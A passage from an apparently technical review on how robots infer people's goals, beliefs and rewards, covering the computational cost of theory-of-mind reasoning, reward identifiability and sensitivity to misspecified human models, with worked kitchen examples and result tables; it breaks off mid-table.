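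No measure of resemblance to human behaviour reliably identified the best practice partner. One measure averaged the differences between simulated and recorded behaviour over features such as speed and acceleration. The model it ranked as most lifelike was practically the best practice partner on the motorway but the worst in the handover task.

Three of the driving models used standard traffic formulas, such as how much distance to keep at a given speed, and almost never crashed. The other three were neural networks trained to imitate the drivers, and they crashed in 45% to 63% of cases. Yet policies trained with the networks did fairly well when tested with the formula models, while those trained with the formula models tended to do badly with the networks. One policy trained and tested with the same formula model even scored lower on that test than policies trained with any of the other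 five models.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that practising with difficult drivers prepared the robot for easier ones. Difficulty alone was not enough, because two models that accelerated and steered at random crashed even more often and produced poor policies. The final tests also used simulated people, including the crash-prone networks, so the policy with the highest average score might not be best on a real motorway. Still, choosing a human model only by how closely it matches recordings may be a mistake.

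### Relying less on the assumptions as data accumulate

Swamy and colleagues hoped for hybrid methods that would rely on assumptions about the person while data are scarce and become more flexible as data accumulate. The hybrid that Sun and colleagues built instead uses the network by default and switches to reward inference when the network's prediction looks unreliable, regardless of how much data it has.

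It is hard to know when to switch. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different starting points and treated disagreement between them as a warning, but the copies often gave the same wrong answer. They also tried waiting to see whether the driver did what the network had predicted. This check was very reliable after 30 time steps, but by then the whole movement was over. It was much less reliable after five.

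The best practical method was a simple classifier trained to recognise bad predictions, which produced the hybrid results in the table. It was trained only on familiar roads, but it learned signs of error, such as a predicted path that leaves the road or runs a stop sign. It would probably miss a plausible but wrong prediction. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the hybrid's better predictions made a robot drive better.

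A hybrid can also loosen gradually, for instance by treating the planner's forecast as though it were worth a fixed number of observations. If the planner gives a driver a probability $p_0$ of yielding, the designer values that forecast at $k$ observations, and the driver has yielded in $y$ of $n$ attempted merges, then a simple estimate is

$$P(\text{yield}) = \frac{k\,p_0 + y}{k + n}.$$

With no data, the robot relies entirely on the planner's forecast. After 1,000 merges, with $k = 20$, the forecast's weight in the estimate falls to 2%.

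In the earlier merging example, the robot tries to merge only if the probability that the driver will yield is at least 0.91. If $p_0$ is 0.95, it tries to merge and so collects the data that the network never got. But if the first driver refuses to yield, the estimate falls to 19/21, or 0.905, and the robot stops trying, even if most drivers would have let it in. Setting $k$ to 100 prevents this, because the robot would then stop only after five refusals in a row. If the planner is wrong and these drivers never yield, the robot would collide five times instead of once.

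## When does extra reasoning about beliefs repay its computation?

Assuming that a person has goals and beliefs can reduce the data a robot needs, but the robot then has more to compute each time it acts. The swapped cupboards are a simple example for comparing this extra computation with its benefit. The bowls are now on the left, and the person comes back and steps left. The robot makes the same assumptions as before, including a probability of 0.8 that the person doesn't know about the swap. Suppose that fetching the right item scores 1 and the wrong one −1.

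A robot that assumes the person has full knowledge is 88% sure that they want a bowl, so it fetches one and expects to score 0.76. But there is a 73% chance that the person wants a mug, so the true expected score is −0.46. A robot that considers the person's beliefs fetches a mug, and its expected score is 0.46. The extra reasoning therefore gains about 0.9 points.

Let $q$ be the probability that the person doesn't know. Fetching a mug has an expected score of $0.76(2q-1)$, and fetching a bowl has the negative of that score. If $q$ is below 0.5, both robots fetch a bowl, so reasoning about beliefs makes the probability more accurate but doesn't improve the score. If $q$ is above 0.5, it raises the expected score by $1.52(2q-1)$, which is 0.30 at $q = 0.6$ and 0.91 at $q = 0.8$.

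The same comparison works for any cheap model and any fuller one. Let $a_0$ be the action that the cheap model recommends, and $U(a)$ the expected score of action $a$ according to the fuller model. The extra reasoning pays if

$$\max_a U(a) - U(a_0) > \text{its cost}.$$

The left side is zero whenever both models lead to the same action. The robot can't calculate the left side without doing the extra reasoning, so it has to estimate how often that reasoning would change its action and how much it would gain from each change.

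Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for every second it spends thinking, because the person is getting closer to the cupboard. At $q = 0.8$, reasoning about beliefs gains 0.9 points, so it is worth doing if it takes up to nine seconds. But if such a swap happens on only one morning in fifty and the robot reasons about beliefs every morning, the average gain is 0.018 points, so the reasoning is worth doing only if it takes less than a fifth of a second.

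Strong habits can remove the gain. If the person takes a bowl on nine mornings out of ten, the probability of "mug" is only 0.23 even at $q = 0.8$, so both robots fetch a bowl. Erratic behaviour also reduces the gain, from 0.91 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.29 at $\beta = 0.25$, because a single step is then weak evidence of either goal. The extra reasoning does harm if the robot's estimate of $q$ is badly wrong. When the estimate is 0.8 but the true value is 0.3, the robot that fetches a mug scores −0.30 on average, and the one that assumes full knowledge scores 0.30.

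### One planning problem per hypothesis

Each combination of goal and belief needs its own plan, and some plans are much harder to compute than others. For a fixed number of steps, a computer can solve an MDP in polynomial time, so the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) proves that the same task is PSPACE-hard for an agent that sees the true state only half the time. Checking a hypothesis about a person can therefore take far more computation if the person is unsure and might look around first than if they know where everything is.

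The number of hypotheses also grows quickly when a person has several goals at once, such as what to drink, what to eat and where to sit. Three goals with four options each give 64 combinations, and ten give over a million. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) analyses when this makes inverse planning intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Inferring the most probable goals is intractable in general, according to the account of the results in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017). It becomes tractable if each goal has few options and either the person has few goals or the best explanation is highly probable. Limiting both the number of actions the observer sees and the number the person can choose from is not enough,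 even if either the number of goals or the number of options per goal is also small.

This supports the usual practice of giving a robot a short list of goals.

The robot must also track what the person believes as things happen. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, studied this as the logic problem of deciding whether a statement about people's beliefs is true after a given series of events, starting from a given situation. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

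Van de Pol and colleagues found no evidence that limiting beliefs about beliefs makes theory of mind tractable, although psychologists often attribute its difficulty to them. The problem is already NP-hard with one agent and no nesting. It becomes tractable if there are few updates and few possible events at each. With $u$ updates and at most $e$ possible events at each, the number of situations to consider can grow by a factor of $e^u$. The Sally-Anne task has one update with two possible events, since either the marble stayed in the basket or Anne moved it unseen. Twenty such updates could multiply the situations by about a million. A robot can easily track the one swap that the person in the kitchen missed, but following a family's comings and goings all day is much harder.

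### Beliefs about beliefs

Nesting still adds work when the robot has to plan as well as keep track. The standard framework is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent is uncertain about the state of the world, $S$. In an interactive POMDP, agent $i$ is uncertain about an interactive state,

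$$IS_i = S \times M_j,$$

which combines the state of the world with a model of the other agent, $j$. That model can include what $j$ believes, wants, can see and can do. Since $j$ may have beliefs about $i$, the definition can go round for ever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define a version with a fixed number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of its partner, a level-2 agent about models up to level 1, and so on.

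If an agent considers at most $M$ models at each level, solving the problem at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models, that is roughly 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Like an ordinary POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-hard for a finite number of steps and undecidable for an infinite number, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Removing the nesting therefore greatly reduces the work, but the remaining problems are still hard.

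An example from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi shows what the extra levels can gain. Two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is randomized again. An agent needs to be more than 90% sure before opening a door is worthwhile, which takes at least two matching growls. If it knows that its partner has been listening too, it can anticipate when the partner will open a door and make the growls it has heard so far useless as evidence. An agent that treats its partner as noise can only assume a constant chance of this. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that the interactive solution is at least as good as the ordinary one and usually better, but their comparison doesn't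 count the computation it requires.

Approximations only partly reduce that computation. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents the beliefs at each level with random samples, which makes beliefs easier to handle but does not address the growing number of possible plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that another method, designed to limit the number of plans, has to track beliefs whose size grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) replaces each POMDP with MDPs, and one version has to solve roughly one MDP per level whenever beliefs change. Like CLIPS, an agent that uses this shortcut assigns no value to gathering information.

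A designer can also allow only one extra layer of reasoning about beliefs. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how people walk past a robot, since someone who expects it to move unpredictably may keep further away. In their grid world, the person could have any of three goals and any of four ideas about how the robot moves, so an observer who knows neither has 12 combinations to check. They assumed that the person could see everything and did not imagine the robot reasoning about them, so each combination took little computation to check. Data from 102 participants showed that people's movements reveal something about how they expect the robot to behave, although the inference may be noisy.

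### How many levels are worth having

Thinking further ahead than a partner does can be as bad as not thinking far enough. Suppose Ann always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Ben notices and plays paper, which wins. If Ben instead reasons that Ann will expect paper and switch to scissors, he plays rock and draws.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij have simulated agents with different depths of reasoning to see how much each level helps. First-order theory of mind means reasoning about what the other player believes and wants, and second-order means also reasoning about how the other player does this. Brooks and Szafir report that De Weerd and colleagues' 2014 work found some benefit from second-order reasoning in competitive games and diminishing returns beyond it. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in De Weerd and colleagues'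 simulations of negotiation, which mixes shared and conflicting interests, higher-order reasoning helped when the negotiation was unpredictable but did more harm than good in simpler settings.

An extra round of reasoning about a partner's beliefs can be decisive even in a purely cooperative game, where nobody has to be outwitted, as it was in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking example. Under their conditions, one round was optimal, so further rounds could not improve the result.

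People don't seem to reason many levels deep about each other's beliefs. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) cites work that puts the average at around 1.5 levels. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) builds such a limit into a formal logic that can describe how a listener copes with a lie too complicated for her to understand. A robot that helps people would, at a third or fourth level, mostly be modelling thoughts its partner isn't having.

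### Starting simple and switching

Even at the first level, a robot doesn't have to consider every belief all the time. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) tested a method that starts with the simplest model and changes it only when the person does something unexpected. "Satisficing" means accepting a good-enough solution.

The experiment recorded 122 people steering a figure through small mazes, 687 runs in all. In some runs, participants could see the whole maze and their exit. In others, they saw four identical exits and learned each one's colour only when it came into view. In the rest, they knew where the exit was but could see only three squares around them.

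The full model allowed for uncertainty about both the exits and the layout. Three simpler models assumed that the person knew the layout, the exit or both. Pöppel and Kopp measured a model's surprise at each action as the negative logarithm of the probability it had given that action, and summed this over a run. The switching method starts with the model that assumes the person knows both. When its total surprise passes a threshold, it compares the three simple models, adopts the one with the lowest total and raises the threshold by half. The table gives average surprise, where lower is better, and computing time relative to the fastest model.

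| Model | Knows everything | Unsure which exit | Unsure of layout | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 553 |
| Assumes both known | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Assumes layout known | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 5 |
| Assumes exit known | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 24 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 26 |

Over all runs, the switching method averaged 34.2 and the full model 43.7, and switching took about 1/21 of the time. The switching method can beat the full model because the full model spreads its probability over many explanations, most of which don't apply to the person being modelled. When people were unsure which exit was theirs, the two methods did not differ significantly.

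The time saved made little difference in these mazes. The simplest model took less than 0.1 milliseconds per action and the full model took about 40 milliseconds, while people took 590 milliseconds to make each move. The saving would matter in a larger problem. The scores measure only how well each model predicted actions. Some participants happened to take the best route without knowing where their exit was, and the switching method assumed they had known. This error doesn't affect predictions of the next step, but it would mislead a robot that needs to know what the person believes.

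In the swapped-cupboard kitchen, a robot that waited for a surprising action before reasoning about beliefs would probably start too late. Before the person moves, the full-knowledge model and the belief model both give a step to the left a probability of 0.5, so that step is equally surprising under either. The full-knowledge model predicts poorly only when the person looks into the left cupboard and then turns right, a turn it gives a probability of 0.21. By then the robot has probably fetched the bowl. The swap itself would be a better trigger, because the robot saw it happen while the person was out.

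### Relying on common ground

The same trigger fits a theory of how people avoid constantly modelling each other. In *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2024) adopt the psychologist Herbert Clark's view that cooperation normally rests on common ground, information that people share and know they share. Drivers keep to the correct side of the road without thinking about one another's beliefs, and start wondering what another driver knows only when a car comes towards them on the wrong side.

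Van der Meulen and colleagues simulated a cooperative card game in which two players who cannot talk try to place 98 cards in order on four piles. Agents that adjusted how eagerly they played to suit their partner scored about 2.6 cards more than agents that considered only their own hands. Once an agent detected no further change in its partner's behaviour or in the score, it assumed common ground and stopped adjusting. Scores then stayed at around 87 to 90 cards.

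If one agent stopped modelling its partner too early, the pair gradually returned to selfish play, or quickly if both stopped too early. They could recover only by modelling each other again. The simulated agents modelled each other by adjusting a few numbers that describe a style of play, which is closer to using a compressed surrogate than to inferring beliefs. The simulation therefore supports relying on a settled arrangement more than it shows how much belief inference would save.

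People may assume that others share their knowledge even when they shouldn't. Roth, Marsella and Barsalou (2022), in *Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind*, asked 60 people to predict where a figure would look for a lost book. Those who had seen the book's location explained their predictions from their own viewpoint significantly more often, although the figure couldn't know where it was. Their predictions showed the same tendency, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the kitchen, taking this shortcut means using the full-knowledge model.

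### Computing the answer in advance

A robot can also do most of the computation before it meets anyone. In amortised inference, designers train a neural network once, on many examples, to approximate the answers a slower method would give. Each later answer then takes very little computation. ToMnet, the network by Rabinowitz and colleagues that predicts agents' behaviour from recordings, is an early example of a learned model of this kind, and Brooks and Szafir note that it can be used to predict false beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant shows a similar effect for planning, since once trained, it worked just as well with its search switched off.

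If training the network takes ten hours of computing and the network saves two seconds each time it replaces a run of the planner, the time saved equals the training time after 18,000 uses. At ten uses a day, one robot would take nearly five years to reach that number, while a thousand robots sharing the network would take less than two days. Even a single robot may benefit sooner, because nobody has to wait while the network trains.

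The network is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on. If everyone in its training data knew where things were, it would learn to give the full-knowledge answer, so it would be faster but still bring the wrong item when someone had missed a swap. To learn the right answer, it needs examples of people missing a swap, which somebody has to generate with a slower model or collect from real people.

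### Deciding when to think about beliefs

Gurney's paper proposes a general rule for when an agent should use theory of mind, aimed at situations of conflict. The agent does so if

$$\lambda_1 I + \lambda_2(1 - A) + \lambda_3\,|R - 1| > \theta.$$

$I$ measures how far the two parties' information differs, and $A$ measures how easily the agent could work out the solution by analysis alone. $R$ is the agent's sophistication divided by its estimate of the other party's. The weights $\lambda$ and the threshold $\theta$ are still unspecified, and Gurney has not yet tested the rule in simulation.

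In the kitchen, suppose the robot uses $q$ for $I$ and the other two terms are zero. If $\theta$ is set to half of $\lambda_1$, the robot reasons about beliefs whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5, which is exactly when doing so starts to help. But if the person takes a bowl on nine mornings out of ten, $q$ is still 0.8, so the robot still does the extra reasoning even though it will fetch a bowl either way. Because the terms are added, the rule can also trigger this reasoning when both parties have the same information. Gurney acknowledges this and suggests that multiplying by $I$ might be better. The model does compare cost with expected payoff to determine whether to continue for another round, and a designer could apply the same comparison to the first round.

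Gurney also gives a practical example of the problem. ASIST, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams and gave the coaches abilities like theory of mind. The coaches made useful contributions, but their theory of mind was largely redundant because people could do very well at the experimental tasks without much social interaction.

Uncertainty about the goal is not a reliable trigger for modelling beliefs either. Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM system adds a belief to its model only if doing so reduces uncertainty enough. In the kitchen example, the robot assigns 88% probability to "bowl" when its model leaves out belief (entropy 0.53 bits), and 73% to "mug" when its model includes it (0.84 bits). The better model has higher entropy, so AutoToM's score would favour the worse one.

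A more direct test is to find the best action if the person knows about the swap and the best action if they don't. If the two are the same, that action is best whatever the value of $q$, and the robot doesn't need to estimate what the person has seen or heard. This happens with the person who nearly always takes a bowl. If the person has no such habit, the two actions differ, and the robot needs to find out whether $q$ is above 0.5. The test takes little computation here because there are only two possible beliefs. With hundreds, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one, which is the computation it was trying to avoid.

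## Can behaviour reveal beliefs and reward?

Two combinations of goal and belief may predict exactly the same behaviour, so a robot with unlimited computing power could check every combination and still not learn what a person wants. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out, and reward functions are seldom identifiable from behaviour alone.

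In the kitchen with the swapped cupboards, suppose the robot doesn't know whether the person knows about the swap and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Someone who wants a mug and missed the swap will probably walk left, and so will someone who wants a bowl and saw it. The robot considered these two cases equally probable at the start, and each step to the left is equally likely in both. "Mug" and "bowl" therefore stay at 0.5 each, however many steps the robot sees.

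As before, the person's reaction to seeing the bowls breaks the tie. If they look into the left cupboard after one step and then turn right, the probability of "mug" rises to 0.88.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Rewards are ambiguous even when the robot knows what the person believes. A robot that assumes the person chooses perfectly can never rule out Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula can, because the formula predicts that somebody who wanted nothing would move at random, which most people don't do.

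A change called potential shaping is harder to detect. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and replace the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the person can't change. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

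For example, let $\Phi$ be 5 at the left cupboard and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Arriving at the cupboard now adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. A person with this reward function would walk around the kitchen exactly as before, but a robot that looked only at the reward for arriving might conclude that they value standing at the left cupboard.

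Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of data leaves. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. If a person follows the Boltzmann formula, unlimited observation determines their reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. Neither change affects how any two policies compare in the same environment, so the robot can plan there as well as it could with the true reward.

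A person who always chooses perfectly reveals less about their reward function than one who sometimes makes mistakes. If the perfect chooser takes a mug every morning, the robot can't tell whether a bowl would be nearly as good or useless to them. It will need to know this when all the mugs are dirty.

Moving reward between outcomes becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a sticky drawer opens nine times in ten and otherwise jams. Someone who values an open drawer at 1 and a jam at 0 gets 0.9 on average from pulling the handle. Someone who values an open drawer at 0 and a jam at 9 also gets 0.9, and pulls it just as often. If a robot oils the drawer so that it never jams, the first person is better off and the second gets nothing. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the new environment differs from the old one in enough places, the data put essentially no limit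 on the learned reward there.

This is a problem for assistants, because helping usually means changing what happens next. It also weakens one of the main arguments for learning rewards, that they carry over to new situations better than policies do. A designer can rule out the drawer problem by making rewards depend only on the current state and action, but other ambiguities remain.

Asking people to compare outcomes gives a different kind of information. If someone always prefers a mug to a bowl and a bowl to nothing, the robot learns the order of their preferences but not their strength, so it can't tell whether they would take a guaranteed bowl over a 50% chance of a mug. Inconsistent answers can reveal that strength. If $\beta$ is 1 and someone picks the mug over the bowl 88% of the time, the mug's value to them must be 2 higher than the bowl's. Noisy comparisons can therefore contain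 more information than perfectly consistent ones, but only if the noise follows the Boltzmann formula and the robot has enough answers to measure it.

Observing people in varied environments also reduces the ambiguity. Watching the two people above use the drawer before and after it is oiled would tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data helps whenever each contains information the other lacks. Within a single environment, though, most sources are ambiguous in similar ways.

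### Telling wants from mistakes

These results assume that the robot knows how people turn wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, a planner turns a person's reward function into a policy, and the planner includes all of the person's biases. An observer who sees a policy $\pi$ has to find a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

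For any reward function, there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. If a person takes a mug every morning, each row of the table gives a possible explanation.

| How the person plans | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Fairly well | A mug |
| As badly as possible | Anything but a mug |
| Does the same thing whatever they want | Nothing |
| Takes whichever action is most rewarding at that moment | To perform exactly the actions they perform |

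All four explanations can predict the person's behaviour perfectly in every situation. If an assistant can't choose between them, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such pair can generate the person's policy with one more short instruction, "run the planner on the reward", so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. But a pair in which the person wants nothing and the planner produces the same actions whatever the reward is barely longer than the policy, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic explanation has to add which of the person's actions are mistakes and how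 bad they are. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity also can't distinguish someone who wants a mug from someone who hates mugs and plans terribly.

Most of this argument follows from the definitions, as long as the programming language can express these operations briefly. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer, and support this with examples. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

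No working system starts with as few assumptions as this one. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula has already ruled out the last three rows of the table. The argument shows that the formula, rather than the data, rules them out, so collecting more behaviour can't confirm that ruling them out was right.

Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that behaviour must be combined with assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions already.

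Looking inside the planner might also help. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob bets as though his is stronger, and she calls. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, anyone who knew what its variables stood for could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but nobody can yet read a person's brain that way.

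Watching how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding can help separate her beliefs from her reward, if we also assume that she plans about equally well in both games. More generally, observing a person in varied environments can resolve the ambiguity if the observer knows that the person chooses optimally. Without that knowledge, varying the environment can't rule out that the person plans as badly as possible, because such a person would do so in every environment.

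Speech also counts as evidence only if people usually ask for what they want, since a person who always acted against their own wishes would also ask for things they didn't want. This is a much milder assumption than a particular value of $\beta$, and assistants such as CLIPS, which combine instructions with actions, gain a lot from it. People's accounts of themselves still aren't conclusive, because their answers about their values can shift with the order of the questions.

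Researchers can also give people a goal and watch how they pursue it. Reddy and colleagues used practice tasks in this way to infer people's mistaken ideas about controls. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and learning directly from it which behaviour indicates which reward. The method still depends on people making the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals as they do on the assigned tasks.

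### Which errors a robot can afford

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors make the inferred reward wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified these errors for the three standard models. For each model, the table shows how a person can behave without misleading a robot that uses the model and has unlimited data.

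| The robot assumes | It finds the best policy if the person | It ranks all policies correctly if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choices | fits the model exactly | (no guarantee) |
| Boltzmann choices | takes the best action most often, and every action sometimes | follows the formula with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | (no simple condition) | fits the model with any amount of noise |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to people's mistakes. If someone who is better off eating fruit salad passes the biscuit tin on the way to it and gives in four times out of ten, the model still correctly infers that the fruit salad is better for them. If they give in six times out of ten, it wrongly infers that the biscuits are better.

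A wrong $\beta$ appears harmless in the table because the robot there can adjust the size of the reward. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives the same behaviour, so a wrong $\beta$ changes how strongly the person seems to want things but not what they seem to prefer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling to handle experts whose reliability the learner has misjudged. In the two-cupboard kitchen, the robot couldn't make this adjustment because it had a fixed value for each goal and had seen only a step or two, so a wrong $\beta$ badly distorted its confidence. A wrong $\beta$ also matters when a robot has to weigh the strength of a preference against the nuisance of an interruption.

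None of the three models can be relied on to give the robot exactly the right answer if the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error in either can cause a large error in the reward. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

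Potential shaping is the reason. Suppose a robot assumes a discount factor of 0.90. It can't detect a shaping term, so its learned reward might include one with $\Phi = 1{,}000$ at the left cupboard. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each visit to that cupboard appears to lower the total reward by $0.01 \times 1{,}000$, or 10. The error can be arbitrarily large because $\Phi$ can be any size.

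The same paper proves that opposite preferences can produce only slightly different behaviour. If a step towards the mugs is worth only 0.02 more to a person than a step away, they walk towards the mugs 50.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$. If they have the same slight preference for bowls, they walk towards the mugs 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the robot's model is enough to confuse the two. The mistake matters little when the person has almost no preference. But a distracted person who badly wants a mug might walk in the same way, and then the mistake matters a lot.

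These are worst cases over every possible reward function, and most designers consider far fewer. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that considering fewer might avoid some of the problems, if the true reward function is still included. In their earlier paper, they note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm when only a single step carries reward. A person who wants one mug is close to that case. The short lists of goals that make inverse planning fast may therefore also prevent some of these errors.

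### How bad the errors are in practice

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of recordings there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by adding a bias at precisely the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues think real people's biases are unlikely to line up with the recordings in this way.

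Their more hopeful result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more popular again. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the ones that the robot infers. Then

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ measures the average difference between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. If $c$ is 1 and $D$ is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error, so better psychology should lead to better inferences.

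The guarantee is sometimes too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also give a limit on $D$ for people who discount the future differently from how the robot assumes they do. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 9, but a model that chose among the five actions at random could never score worse than 1.6.

Their experiments are more reassuring than that number, because the inferred reward got worse gradually as the person's biases grew. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could travel to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Some of these simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. In *Lunar Lander*, the robot had to infer where the player was trying to land.

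Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a network to imitate them. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The robot's estimate of the landing site steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards this network.

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two lists of parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the preferences. Two reward functions with tiny values can also be very close together even when their preferences are opposite. They also criticise the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, and point out that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

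According to both papers, small errors can be disastrous in principle, but they differ on how often this will happen. The experiments cover only the easiest cases, since the robot had to infer just one number in each. That is fairly close to a choice between a mug and a bowl, but much simpler than learning everything someone cares about at home.

Larger errors in the human model seriously harm reward inference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared different kinds of irrational people in simulated driving and randomly generated decision problems. Inference was far worse when the robot wrongly assumed that a person followed the Boltzmann formula than when it correctly modelled the person's irrationality. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward without noticing a larger one further away. A robot using the Boltzmann model would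 have to infer that the larger reward isn't much better.

### Learning the biases from data

A designer who doesn't know what mistakes people make could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A robot that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

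Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed planner with a neural network that learns to turn rewards into actions as the person does. They then ran the network in reverse to infer the reward behind new behaviour. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed one further assumption, which differed between two versions of the method. In one, the robot was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, it was given no rewards, but the network started training as a copy of an optimal planner.

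They tested both on 12 simulated people in 14-by-14 grid worlds. One was optimal, one short-sighted, one too confident and one too cautious, and two were tempted by nearby rewards in different ways. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the best possible reward a robot earned when it planned with the reward function it had inferred.

| Method | All 12 people | Optimal person | Boltzmann person |
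|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned biases, many rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned biases, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned biases, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choices | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

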